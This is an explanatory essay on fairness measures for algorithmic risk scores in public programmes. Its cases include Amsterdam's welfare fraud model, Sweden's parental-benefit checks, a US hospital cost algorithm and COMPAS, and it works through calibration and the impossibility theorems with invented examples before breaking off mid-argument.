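The bias reversed direction, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also flagged more applications than the city had hoped, and was hardly better than the caseworkers at finding ones that deserved investigation. It probably flagged too many because it was trained on records in which more than half the applications deserved investigation, which made the cut-off of 0.56 too low for ordinary applicants. A higher cut-off could have fixed the excess.

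Nobody has explained the flip, though chance may account for part of it. If 800 men and 800 women had applied and the model had wrongly flagged 10% of the men, that would be 80 men. A rate 22% higher for women would mean 98 women, and a gap that large would occur by chance about one time in seven. But the city had approved the model because its errors were balanced on past data, and the pilot produced no evidence that they would stay balanced for new applicants.

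In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later told the council that it would have been hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". Members of the project team had wanted about another year to refine the model. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, gives a more favourable account, in which the pilot did well on its chosen measures and ended because of the city council's concerns. That account is hard to reconcile with the pilot results or with Groot Wassink's explanation.

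The register now lists Smart Check as out of use, and a city welfare adviser said in 2025 that Amsterdam would not use AI to evaluate welfare applicants again. Caseworkers again do the first review of applications. The city's own analysis found that their mistakes fall more heavily on women and Dutch nationals, and Pulitzer Center reporting found that the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the process.

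### People whom nobody investigates

An auditor needs to know whether people in all four boxes of the table made a mistake, but a fraud check shows this only for the people investigated, who fill two of the boxes. The records therefore don't distinguish false negatives from true negatives.

The auditor can still calculate the allocation rate, precision, the false discovery rate and the false positive share, because these need only the results of investigations and the size of each group. The auditor cannot calculate recall, the false negative rate or the false positive rate. This is a practical argument for Amsterdam's choice of measure, in addition to the moral one.

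Amsterdam filled the gap with its caseworkers' opinions, counting an unflagged application as a true negative if a caseworker had also seen no need for an investigation. If the model and the caseworker both overlooked a problem, the error would have counted as a correct decision, making the model's recall look higher than it was.

Investigating everyone would solve the problem, and until 2007 Amsterdam's policy was to visit the home of every applicant. Investigating a random sample is far less intrusive and still lets an agency estimate its error rates. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 claims, and its model selects 200, of which 80 contain mistakes. The agency also investigates 500 claims drawn at random and finds mistakes in 50, or 10%. This suggests that about 1,000 of the 10,000 claims contain mistakes. The model caught 80 of these, so its recall is about 8%. It also selected 120 of the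 roughly 9,000 correct claims, so its false positive rate is about 1.3%.

With 500 random checks, the true share of claims with mistakes could easily be anywhere from about 7.4% to 12.6%, and the recall anywhere from 6% to 11%. Estimates for separate groups are rougher because each uses only part of the sample. To get these estimates, the agency also has to investigate several hundred people who made no mistake.

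### Sweden's parental-benefit model

Sweden's Social Insurance Agency, Försäkringskassan, did have a random sample. It pays an allowance to parents who miss work to look after a sick child, and it used a machine-learning model to choose which of them to investigate. Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden's Suspicion Machine* analyses 6,129 investigations from 2017. The model had chosen 5,082 of them, and the agency had drawn the other 1,047 at random. The agency refused to release the data, but the inspectorate that supervises it provided a copy.

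The reporters used the random cases to reconstruct the whole table. Men made up 43.94% of the random sample, so the reporters estimated that 429,614 of the 977,730 applicants that year were men. They multiplied this number by the share of sampled men who had mistakes to estimate the total number of men with mistakes, then subtracted those the model had caught to estimate how many it had missed. They repeated the calculation for each group. Each figure below is the first group's rate divided by the second group's.

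| | Selection rate | False positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign background compared with Swedish background | About 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| Women compared with men | More than 1.5 | More than 1.7 | 0.93 |
| No degree compared with degree | More than 3.3 | More than 3 | 1.19 |
| Income below the median compared with above | 2.97 | More than 3 | 1.09 |

As in Amsterdam, judging the model by precision reverses the verdict for people of foreign background, meaning those born abroad or with two parents born abroad. In proportion to their numbers, the model selected them about 2.5 times as often as people of Swedish background, caught about three times as many with mistakes and wrongly selected 2.4 times as many without. An official who cares about the yield of investigations could conclude that the model was, if anything, too hard on people of Swedish background. A parent of foreign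 background who had filled in every form correctly would disagree, because the model was more likely to select them wrongly.

Women fared worse than men whichever measure is used. The model selected them more often, wrongly selected them more often and was less precise when it selected them. In the random sample, women made no more mistakes than men, so a higher base rate cannot explain the gap. Without that sample, nobody could have checked a claim by the agency that women were more likely to make mistakes.

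The model selected about one applicant in 190, so the average false positive rate was below 1%, and even a large ratio between groups means a small difference in percentage points. The false negative rate was much higher. In a random sample that the agency used for its fraud estimates, 20.2% of applications included at least one day paid in error. If the same was true in 2017, nearly 200,000 applicants had made a mistake, and 5,082 investigations could have caught fewer than 3% of them. Those the model did not select were more often men, graduates, higher earners and people of Swedish background.

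The reporters resampled the data 10,000 times to check that the gaps were unlikely to be due to chance. The random sample contained only about 460 men, though, so its estimate of how often men make mistakes could be off by three or four percentage points. The data also does not separate honest mistakes from fraud. Because the inspectorate supplied each characteristic separately, the reporters could not examine women of foreign background as a group.

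### The agency's defence and the model's suspension

The false positive rate matters because an investigation can harm people who are wrongly selected. Lighthouse Reports (2024) found that the investigations were invasive and delayed payments, and that some parents had no money for basic essentials. Anders Viseth, the official in charge of the model, argued that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human investigator always makes the final decision. But the agency had written its own fairness test, which suggests that it recognised selection could be harmful.

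Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, opened an inquiry in June 2025. Its opening letter, *Tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen*, mentions the Lighthouse Reports article among the reasons. The agency replied on 5 September that it had taken the model out of use just over a month earlier and had no plans to bring it back. IMY's *Beslut efter tillsyn enligt dataskyddsförordningen* (2025) closed the case on 18 November because the processing had ended, without deciding whether the model had been lawful.

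The timing suggests that the inquiry had some influence, but the agency gave other reasons. It told Computer Weekly, in *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*, that it had withdrawn the model to check whether it complied with the European Union's new AI law. It also said that it now receives absence data from employers, which it expects to be fairly accurate. A progress report from Försäkringskassan (2026) describes work on parental benefit checks that use the monthly figures employers send to the tax authority. Comparing a claim with an employer's records tests that claim directly, rather than guessing from the characteristics of people who made mistakes before. Errors in these comparisons could still differ between groups, for instance if some employers keep poor records, and the agency would again need random checks to find out.

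### People whom the body has housed

In housing, the unobserved outcomes are what would have happened to the people selected if they had not been housed. Someone whom a flat kept from harm can look the same in the records as someone who would have been safe without it, so an auditor cannot tell from the records how many of the people housed were in need.

Under Scheme 1, 240 of the 300 people housed in A were in need. If a flat prevents half of the harm that would otherwise occur, only 120 of those 240 come to harm. An auditor who treats recorded harm as need would then find a precision of 40% in A instead of 80%. The auditor would also find a recall of 34% instead of 51% in A, and 13% instead of 23% in B.

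This can make the scheme look better targeted in B than in A only because its flats prevented less harm in B. If true precision were 80% in both, but flats prevented half of the harm in A and a quarter in B, precision would appear to be 40% in A and 60% in B.

Random checks do not help here, because no investigation can reveal what would have happened to someone who got a flat if they had not got one. A lottery can show this for a group, because the people who lose the draw can be compared with those who win. Scheme 2 draws lots for 100 places among the 300 people in B's middle band. About half of the 200 who lose come to harm, so about half of the winners would have come to harm without a place. This comparison is impossible for B's high band under Scheme 2, and for the high band of either group under Scheme 1, because everyone in those bands gets a place.

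For people at the top of the list, an auditor has to rely on similar applicants who missed out on housing for some other reason, as Allegheny County did when it trained its updated model on people who had not received housing. Some of those people, such as those staff could not reach, may have been at greater risk than the people who moved in. Two applicants with the same score may also differ in ways the records do not capture.

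## Calibration: whether a score means the same for each group

Error rates measure how often the scheme selected people, given whether they actually came to harm. A caseworker, by contrast, knows an applicant's score but not whether the applicant will come to harm, so she needs to know how often people with that score do. The score is calibrated if people with the same score come to harm equally often in every group.

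### The definition

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, give a precise definition. A tool sorts people into bins and gives each bin a score between 0 and 1, intended as a probability. The tool is calibrated within groups if, in every bin, the share of each group's members who have the condition equals the bin's score. For groups A and B and any score *s*:

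P(need | score = *s*, group A) = P(need | score = *s*, group B) = *s*

The philosopher Hu (2024) also gives a weaker form in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, which drops the final "= *s*". At each score, the outcome must then be equally common in every group, but its rate need not equal the score. This form suits scores that are not probabilities, such as Allegheny County's, which runs from 1 to 10.

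Real scores rarely mean exactly the same thing for each group, so *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures the discrepancy. It takes the difference between the groups' outcomes at each score, then averages these differences, with weights that depend on how far both groups are represented at each score. Differences in opposite directions cancel out in the average, so a score that understates one group's need in the high band and overstates it in the low band could look almost calibrated. An auditor should therefore look at the separate differences too.

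Calibration matters to the applicant as well as the caseworker. Suppose a score of eight meant a 60% chance of harm for women and 40% for men. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, a caseworker who knew this would have a clear incentive to treat people with the same score differently. If the score were calibrated, she would have no such reason to give a man's score of eight less weight than a woman's.

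### Calibration and precision

Precision, the share of selected people who are in need, averages over everyone the body selects, whereas calibration compares people who have the same score. The three schemes in the invented example show the difference.

| | Scheme 1: A and B | Scheme 2: A and B | Scheme 3: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| In need, high band | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% | 80% and 80% |
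| In need, middle band | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 50% |
| In need, low band | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% | 20% and 20% |
| Precision | 80% and 80% | 80% and 65% | 80% and 66% |

Calibration is a property of the score, and the body used the same score in every scheme, so an auditor who checked only calibration could not tell the scheme that gives B 100 places from the one that gives it 200. Precision does change, because Schemes 2 and 3 fill some of B's places from the middle band.

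Precision can also differ between the groups under a single cut-off. With 1,000 places, the body could house everyone in the high and middle bands. Precision would then be 65% in A and 57.5% in B, because half of the people selected from A come from the high band but only a quarter of those from B. Some papers, including *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), nevertheless give predictive parity as another name for calibration.

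Flats that prevent harm also distort an audit of calibration, because the auditor checks the score against later records. Suppose again that a flat halves the harm. Under Scheme 2, all 100 people in B's high band get a flat, and 40% of them still come to harm. In A's high band, 80 of the 200 people who get a flat come to harm, as do 80 of the 100 who don't, for an overall rate of 53%. The auditor would conclude that the score understates need in A, although it is perfectly calibrated.

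### Calibration and ranking

A scheme with few places also needs its score to put people in the right order. *Towards Fair Predictions* (Wang, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a medical model correctly predicts which of two patients from different groups will be first to have an event such as a heart attack. It also describes a simpler version of this measure for yes-or-no outcomes, which fits the invented example.

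If one person in need from A and one person not in need from B are picked at random, the person in need has the higher score 84% of the time, counting ties as half. For a person in need from B and a person not in need from A, the figure is only 64%. The score is calibrated in every band, yet B's applicants in need are much less likely than A's to outrank someone from the other group who is not in need.

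Wang and colleagues argue that order matters more than calibration when resources are limited, and add that a perfectly calibrated model can rank people in completely the wrong order. The second claim is true only of the weaker form of calibration. If 20% of people in the "high" band and 80% in the "low" band were in need in both groups, the groups would match at every score, but the body would house the wrong people. Scores that equal the true rates cannot produce the wrong order, because a higher score always goes with a higher share in need.

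### A calibrated score that cannot find the neediest

Even the strict form allows very coarse scores. Kleinberg and colleagues give the extreme case, in which two groups have the same base rate and the tool gives everyone that rate as their score. The tool is calibrated, but it can't distinguish one person from another.

The same thing can happen to one group alone. Suppose the public body holds few records on B, so its tool gives all 1,000 members the group average of 35%. Exactly 350 of them are in need, so the score is calibrated. A's members keep their scores of 80%, 50% and 20%. With 400 places, the body takes 300 people from A's high band and 100 from A's middle band. Nobody from B gets a place, although 100 of B's applicants are as likely to be in need as those in A's high band. The body reaches 290 people in need, compared with 320 under Scheme 1.

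Reserving 200 places for B would help only partly, because the body would have to fill them by lottery, and so would reach only about half as many people in need as it would using B's original scores. Comparing the two groups at the same score would not reveal the problem, since the groups no longer have any scores in common.

*Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* describes earlier work showing that a designer can deliberately make a score appear calibrated by ignoring information about a group. That work compares the tactic to redlining, in which lenders judged people by their neighbourhood instead of their own finances. An auditor cannot detect the tactic from the scores and outcomes alone. To tell whether a score is needlessly coarse, the auditor has to know what other information was available.

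### A health programme that ranked patients by cost

So far the example has assumed that need is known. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known study of what happens when it is not. It examined a programme at a large US academic hospital that gave patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments.

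A commercial model ranked the patients by using one year's insurance claims to predict the next year's medical costs. Race was not among its inputs. The hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients from 2013 to 2015 with the patients' later costs and health records.

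The score was well calibrated for costs but not for illness. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8, a difference of 26.3%. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score. The researchers ran checks to rule out a large effect of the programme itself on these health measures.

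Both results have the same cause. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than white patients. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to reach the same predicted cost. All the patients had insurance, so lack of cover cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest other barriers to care, including transport, work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and discrimination by doctors.

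An audit of allocation rates would not have revealed this either. Black patients made up 11.9% of the sample but 19.2% of those enrolled, so the programme appeared to favour them. The doctors' judgement had made little difference to that share, since random selection among patients with similar scores would have produced 18.3%.

### Predicting illness instead of cost

The researchers then used the hospital's data to train three new models that differed only in the outcome each predicted. The table shows the patients each model placed in the top 3%.

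| Outcome predicted | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. That group also accounted for more of the illness and less of the spending, so the change would have been less useful to a hospital that mainly wanted to cut costs.

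In a simulation that kept the programme at its actual size, Black patients made up 17.2% of those enrolled for having the highest predicted costs and 29.2% of those enrolled for having the most predicted illness.

The study's best-known figures, a rise from 17.7% to 46.5%, come from a different exercise. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier white patient above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient below it, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This used patients' actual illnesses, which are not available to any model in advance, and it only moved white patients out and Black patients in. The 46.5% is therefore a better indication of the size of the disparity than of what a new model would achieve.

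### Later work on biased proxies

The model's manufacturer repeated the analysis on almost 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. Predicting a mixture of health and cost reduced this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Diagnosed illness is also an imperfect proxy, because people who seldom see a doctor may never get a diagnosis. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) describes a model that predicts whether a doctor has diagnosed someone with diabetes. The model understates the risk of having the disease for every group, but most for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients. If something similar happened at the hospital, the true gap in illness was wider than the researchers measured.

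Obermeyer and colleagues' *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, quoted in *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment* (2021), advises focusing on what a model predicts, not on the variables it uses. They argue that a model aimed at a biased proxy will be biased whatever its inputs. In *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2023) show that the inputs can still make matters worse. Suppose two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area. That person has probably committed fewer offences, since fewer lead to the same record there, but is more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighbourhood to a model improves its predictions of arrest and can worsen its predictions of offending. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove that leaving a variable out improves predictions of the true outcome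 if, among people who are otherwise alike, the variable is correlated with the proxy and the true outcome in opposite directions.

Heavy policing can hurt or help a group, depending on the scheme. If the scheme assigns burdens, heavy policing can bring the group more of them. Allegheny County's housing score counts a jail booking as a harm, so heavy policing could move a group up the list for housing. The score also counts inpatient mental health stays, so poor access to psychiatric care could move the same group down.

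An auditor therefore has to test a score against a second measure of need. *RISED* (2026), a framework for evaluating medical tools, sets three conditions for that measure. It must not derive from the outcome the model predicts, a clinician must be able to defend it as a measure of need rather than service use, and it must come from outside the data the model uses. If no measure qualifies, the framework treats the result as information rather than as a pass or a fail. The deaths that Allegheny County compared with its scores seem to meet at least the first condition. Comparing scores with deaths separately for each racial group would show whether the same score corresponds to the same risk of death in every group.

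### Whether practice changed

New York officials responded quickly to the study, telling the insurer UnitedHealth in 2019 to show that its Impact Pro algorithm was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*. The manufacturer and the researchers planned to include their improvements in a future version of the model. Milliman (2020), which sells risk models, tested two of its own that rely on diagnoses and reported no racial bias. However, the company had an interest in that result, and diagnoses depend on access to care.

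Five years later, Obermeyer (2024) told a US Senate committee in *AI will transform medicine and the health care system* that many of the biased algorithms "remain in use today" and that developers still sold cost predictions as predictions of health needs. Obermeyer has a financial interest, having co-founded a company that evaluates such algorithms, but the payment system gives the claim some support. *Challenges in predicting future high-cost patients for care management interventions* (2023) explains that some Medicare payment models reward providers for reducing expensive care such as hospital stays. Providers paid this way have a reason to look for expensive patients.

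Federal rules now cover these tools, though their future is uncertain. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* describes a 2024 rule that requires health organisations to make reasonable efforts to identify the risk of discrimination in the tools they use. They had to comply by May 2025, but the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage* reports doubts about whether the government would enforce the requirement. A court struck down other parts of the rule in October 2025 (Federal Register, 2026). The government has also proposed that developers no longer have to disclose how they built and tested their clinical AI tools, according to Healthcare Dive. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, argues that health systems are adopting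 AI faster than they are developing ways to detect disparities.

### Calibration as a minimum requirement

Kleinberg and colleagues call calibration "clearly crucial" for a risk tool, and the invented example supports them. Scheme 1 reaches the most people in need only because a high score means the same in both groups. If 90% of B's middle band were in need, the body would house people from A's high band, where the share is 80%, ahead of people from B who were more likely to be in need. A public body can also check calibration on past cases before it knows how many places it will have. Some philosophers go further and treat calibration as the only statistical measure that fairness requires.

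However, calibration offers limited protection as a minimum standard because it is easy to meet. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* reports that a model is often calibrated by default if its data contain enough information that correlates with group membership. The hospital's model was calibrated for cost even though nobody gave it patients' race.

Hu challenges the idea that calibration makes a score mean the same for each person, because everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose B's middle band contains 150 women, of whom 70% are in need, and 150 men, of whom 30% are. Half of the band is still in need, the same as in A's, so the score is calibrated for A and B. But a caseworker who reads a woman's score as a 50% chance of need will underestimate her risk. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every possible group, because for any other tool someone could define a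 group made up entirely of the people it got wrong.

A public body can limit this problem by checking calibration in the groups it can identify, including combinations such as older women, until the groups become too small to give reliable results. These checks would have caught the error in B's middle band. They do not answer Hu's question of which group's rate a caseworker should apply to an applicant, since the same woman may also be a veteran, a parent and a recent arrival, and each of those groups may have a different rate.

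## Why the measures cannot all be equal at once

The three schemes in the invented example use the same applicants, score and 400 places, but each performs best on a different measure.

| | Scheme 1: A and B | Scheme 2: A and B | Scheme 3: A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | 30% and 10% | 20% and 20% | 21% and 19% |
| Recall | 51% and 23% | 34% and 37% | 36% and 36% |
| False positive rate | 11% and 3% | 7.5% and 10.8% | 7.9% and 10% |
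| Precision | 80% and 80% | 80% and 65% | 80% and 66% |
| Score calibrated | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People in need who get a place | 320 | 290 | 293 |

Scheme 1 has equal precision and reaches the most people in need. Scheme 2 has equal allocation rates and Scheme 3 has equal recall. None has equal false positive rates. The body could change the gaps by dividing the places differently, but it could not remove them all.

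### An equation from the two-by-two table

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, gives an equation that links the measures. It follows from the two-by-two table in three steps.

A group of *N* people with base rate *p* contains *p* × *N* people in need, so it has *p* × *N* × recall true positives.

Precision then gives the number of wrong selections, or false positives. If precision is 80%, there is one wrong selection for every four right ones. In general, there are (1 − precision) ÷ precision wrong selections for each right one, so the number of false positives is *p* × *N* × recall × (1 − precision) ÷ precision.

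The false positive rate divides this by the number of people not in need, which is (1 − *p*) × *N*. The *N* cancels, leaving:

false positive rate = [*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − precision) ÷ precision] × recall

For group A under Scheme 1, this gives 0.47 ÷ 0.53 × 0.25 × 0.51, or 11%. For group B it gives 0.35 ÷ 0.65 × 0.25 × 0.23, or 3%. Both match the table.

The first term depends only on the base rate and is 0.89 for A and 0.54 for B. If precision and recall were both equal, A's false positive rate would have to be 1.65 times B's. If precision and the false positive rate were both equal, B's recall would have to be 1.65 times A's. The body can choose which of the three measures differ between A and B, but at least one must.

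The only useful exception is a precision of 100%, which makes the middle term zero for both groups. Suppose the body knew exactly who was in need and drew lots among those 820 people. About 229 places would go to A and 171 to B. Recall would be 49% in both groups, and every place would go to someone in need. The allocation rates would still differ, at 23% and 17%, because a group's allocation rate equals *p* × recall ÷ precision.

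### The COMPAS dispute

The equation explains a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined defendants scored in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014. It counted scores of five or more as high risk and concluded that the tool was biased against Black defendants.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
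|---|---|---|
| Base rate (reoffended within two years) | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 47.7% |

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was about equally reliable for both groups. The counts in *Fairness in machine learning* (Chouldechova and Long, 2020) imply a precision of about 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. ProPublica had looked at people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe looked at people labelled high-risk, and both had correct figures. Amsterdam's fraud model later produced a similar reversal between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

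Part of the gap ProPublica found was unavoidable for any tool that met Northpointe's standard of equality. If precision and recall had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The actual ratio was 1.9, mainly because recall was also higher for Black defendants (72% against 52%). Chouldechova found that the error rates were also unequal at higher cut-offs.

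These base rates come from arrests, which are a proxy outcome for crime. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the legal scholar Deborah Hellman describes a 1976 US Supreme Court case about a law that let women buy low-alcohol beer at 18 and men only at 21. The state defended the law by citing higher arrest rates for drunk driving among young men. Justice Brennan answered that the police might arrest reckless young men while reckless young women were "chivalrously escorted home". If policing inflates one group's recorded base rate, the equation still holds for the records, but policing causes part of the gap that the equation makes unavoidable.

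Northpointe changed its name to Equivant in 2017. In 2020, Hellman described COMPAS as a tool that many states used for bail, sentencing and parole.

### The theorem about scores

The equation applies to one cut-off at a time. Kleinberg and colleagues proved a related result about the scores themselves, which holds wherever the cut-off falls. They set three conditions:

- The score is calibrated within each group.
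- People in need have the same average score in both groups.
- People not in need have the same average score in both groups.

They proved that all three can hold only if the groups have the same base rate or the tool predicts perfectly.

The score in the invented example meets the first condition and fails the other two. People in need have an average score of 60% in A and 47% in B, while people not in need average 35% in A and 29% in B.

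A short argument shows why no other score could do better. A calibrated score's average across a group equals the group's base rate, *p*. Suppose the average score is *x* among people in need and *y* among everyone else, in both A and B. Then in each group *p* = *p* × *x* + (1 − *p*) × *y*, which rearranges to *p* ÷ (1 − *p*) = *y* ÷ (1 − *x*). The right side is the same for both groups, but the left side is 0.89 for A and 0.54 for B. The averages can match across the groups only if *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means that everyone in need scores 100% and everyone else scores zero.

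This argument applies to any method of scoring, so the same conflict arises whether a caseworker ranks people by judgement or a statistical model does.

The conflict is also older than COMPAS. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Smola and Smola, 2026) traces it to research on school and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s, and shows that two conditions can be enough to produce it. If the same share of each group receives each score, and people with the same score are equally likely to be in need in both groups, then the groups must have the same base rate.

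Smola and Smola also prove that a scheme can pass any finite list of measures and still fail another, even when base rates are equal. Many such failures would give nobody reason to complain, because their definition of a measure includes the average of almost anything in people's records, such as their age. *Trade-offs between Group Fairness Metrics in Societal Resource Allocation* (2022) shows, more narrowly, that measures of how much each group gains from a service can also conflict.

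### Closing several gaps at once

The theorems rule out exact equality on every measure at once, but they do not show that closing one gap always opens another. A scheme that starts with large gaps may be able to shrink all of them.

Suppose the body had first given 350 places to A, covering its whole high band and 50 people in its middle band, and only 50 places to B's high band. The gaps between A and B would be 30 percentage points in allocation rates, 45 in recall, 14 in false positive rates and 4 in precision. Moving 50 places from A's middle band to B's high band produces Scheme 1. The gaps fall to 20, 28, 8 and zero, and 15 more people in need get a place.

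*A Unified View of Group Fairness Tradeoffs Using Partial Information Decomposition* (2024) offers a more general way to see which gaps can shrink together. It measures each gap by how much a person's group reveals about something else, in bits, the standard unit of information. On this scale a basic rule of information theory connects the gaps:

allocation gap + prediction gap = base-rate gap + error-rate gap

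The allocation gap is how much a person's group reveals about whether the scheme selects them. The prediction gap is how much their group reveals about their need once the selection decision is known, so it covers both precision, which is the share of selected people who are in need, and the same share among people who were not selected. The error-rate gap is how much their group reveals about selection once their need is known.

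The body cannot change the base-rate gap by reallocating places. If it shrinks the error-rate gap, the sum of the two gaps on the left falls by the same amount. Going from Scheme 1 to Scheme 3 cuts the error-rate gap from 37 thousandths of a bit to less than one, and the sum on the left falls from 47 to 11. The prediction gap grows, but by much less than the allocation gap shrinks. Once the error rates are equal, the sum can fall no further, and any further cut in one of the gaps on the left adds the same amount to the other.

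### Almost equal measures

Few public bodies would insist on exact equality, but Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions nearly perfect. They did not work out how far the base rates could differ, or how inaccurate the predictions could be, within a tolerance that would be practical to use.

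Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, counted the combinations of false positive rate, false negative rate and precision, in whole percentage points, that two groups could have under Chouldechova's equation. Allowing gaps of up to ten points in these measures, instead of none, raised the count from 3,640 to 199,314. With gaps of up to five points, many combinations remained even when the groups' base rates differed by almost 20 points, especially when both base rates were near 50%.

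They then paired outcomes with characteristics such as sex or race in five real datasets, including Ukrainian school exams, Taiwanese loans and US census records, which gave 32 cases. In 29 of them, people could be selected so that all three measures were nearly equal for at least one number of places. One of the three failures was a German exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural pupils and 9% for urban ones.

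*Embracing Contradiction* (2025) cites this work as evidence that the impossibility theorems often overstate the trade-offs in practice. But Bell and colleagues used the recorded outcomes to search for their selections, whereas a public body has to choose before it knows who will come to harm. Their results show that nearly fair selections exist, but, as they acknowledge, finding a model that makes them is a separate problem.

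A tolerance in percentage points can also be too loose when a scheme selects very few people. Sweden's parental-benefit model would easily have met a five-point limit on false positive rates, despite the 2.4-fold gap between parents of foreign and Swedish background.

Suppose that, in the invented example, the body gives A 150 places in the high band and 70 in the middle band, and gives B 100 and 80.

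| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation rate | 22% | 18% |
| Recall | 33% | 34% |
| False positive rate | 12% | 9% |
| Precision | 70% | 67% |

Every gap is now below five points, although the base rates differ by 12 points. But only 275 people in need get a flat, compared with 320 under Scheme 1 and 293 under Scheme 3. The body brought the two precision figures closer together partly by choosing worse within A, where 70 middle-band applicants get flats while 150 high-band applicants get none, and this does nothing for B. If the body reported only the gaps, it would look better than it did under any of the three schemes.

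### What equal recall cost in four programmes

Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020), in *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, asked a different question, which was how much overall precision a programme loses when it equalises recall. They studied three models built with public agencies and one built on public data:

- Johnson County, Kansas, wanted to offer mental health support to 500 people at risk of returning to jail.
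- San Jose, California, wanted to find the apartment buildings most likely to have serious safety violations.
- El Salvador's education ministry wanted to find the 10,000 students in one region who were most likely to drop out.
- The public data came from DonorsChoose, a crowdfunding site for schools, and the task was to find 1,000 projects likely to miss their funding goals.

The unadjusted models had large gaps in recall. In Johnson County, recall was 40% to 100% higher for white people than for Black people. The researchers set a separate cut-off for each group using one period's data, then tested them on a later period, as an agency would have to. The gaps shrank substantially in all four programmes, and precision changed by no more than one percentage point.

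By comparison, moving from Scheme 1 to Scheme 3 lowers overall precision from 80% to 73%. One reason for the difference is that the example has only three bands, so the body has to swap people with an 80% chance of need for people with a 50% chance. With a finer score, it could swap people just above one cut-off for people just below another, whose chances may be almost the same. Rodolfa and colleagues suggest something similar, and expect equal recall to lower precision more in programmes with more places or with a model that predicts much less well for one group.

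The adjustment was less stable for small groups. Hispanic people made up about 11% of the Johnson County data, and the gap between their recall and white people's varied much more over time. The study compared groups only on recall, so it does not show that recall, precision and false positive rates can all be equal together. If recall is equal but base rates differ, Chouldechova's equation still requires a gap in precision, false positive rates or both.

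Another approach is to change the data so that base rates look equal, but this does not make the groups' circumstances equal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) describes a hiring study by Sariola and colleagues (2026) that resampled its data in this way. The usual measures then indicated parity, but the researchers still found a disparity of about 10% when they checked against data from audit studies, which are experiments that test how employers treat applicants.

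A public body can sometimes change the real base rates. If one group makes more mistakes on benefit claims because the form is confusing, a clearer form could narrow the gap before any model scores the claims. Changing base rates through incentives is more difficult to do fairly. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) models people who decide whether to follow a rule partly based on how the scheme will treat them. If one group generally finds the rule harder to follow, equal precision requires the authority to set different rewards or penalties for each group, which creates a new inequality.

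### Hedden's argument from coins

Since some gaps will remain, a public body has to decide which are unfair. Philosophers disagree about this. In 2021 Brian Hedden argued in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that calibration is the only common measure that fairness might require.

Hedden imagines giving people differently weighted coins, each labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and assigning the people at random to two rooms. The procedure is to predict heads for every coin whose labelled chance is above 50%. The results below assume that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labelled chances imply.

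| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| Base rate (coins landing heads) | 50% | 50% |
| Share predicted heads | 60% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Precision | 75% | 60% |

The base rates are equal, yet the rooms differ on every other measure in the table. The labels themselves are perfectly calibrated. Hedden's argument runs as follows:

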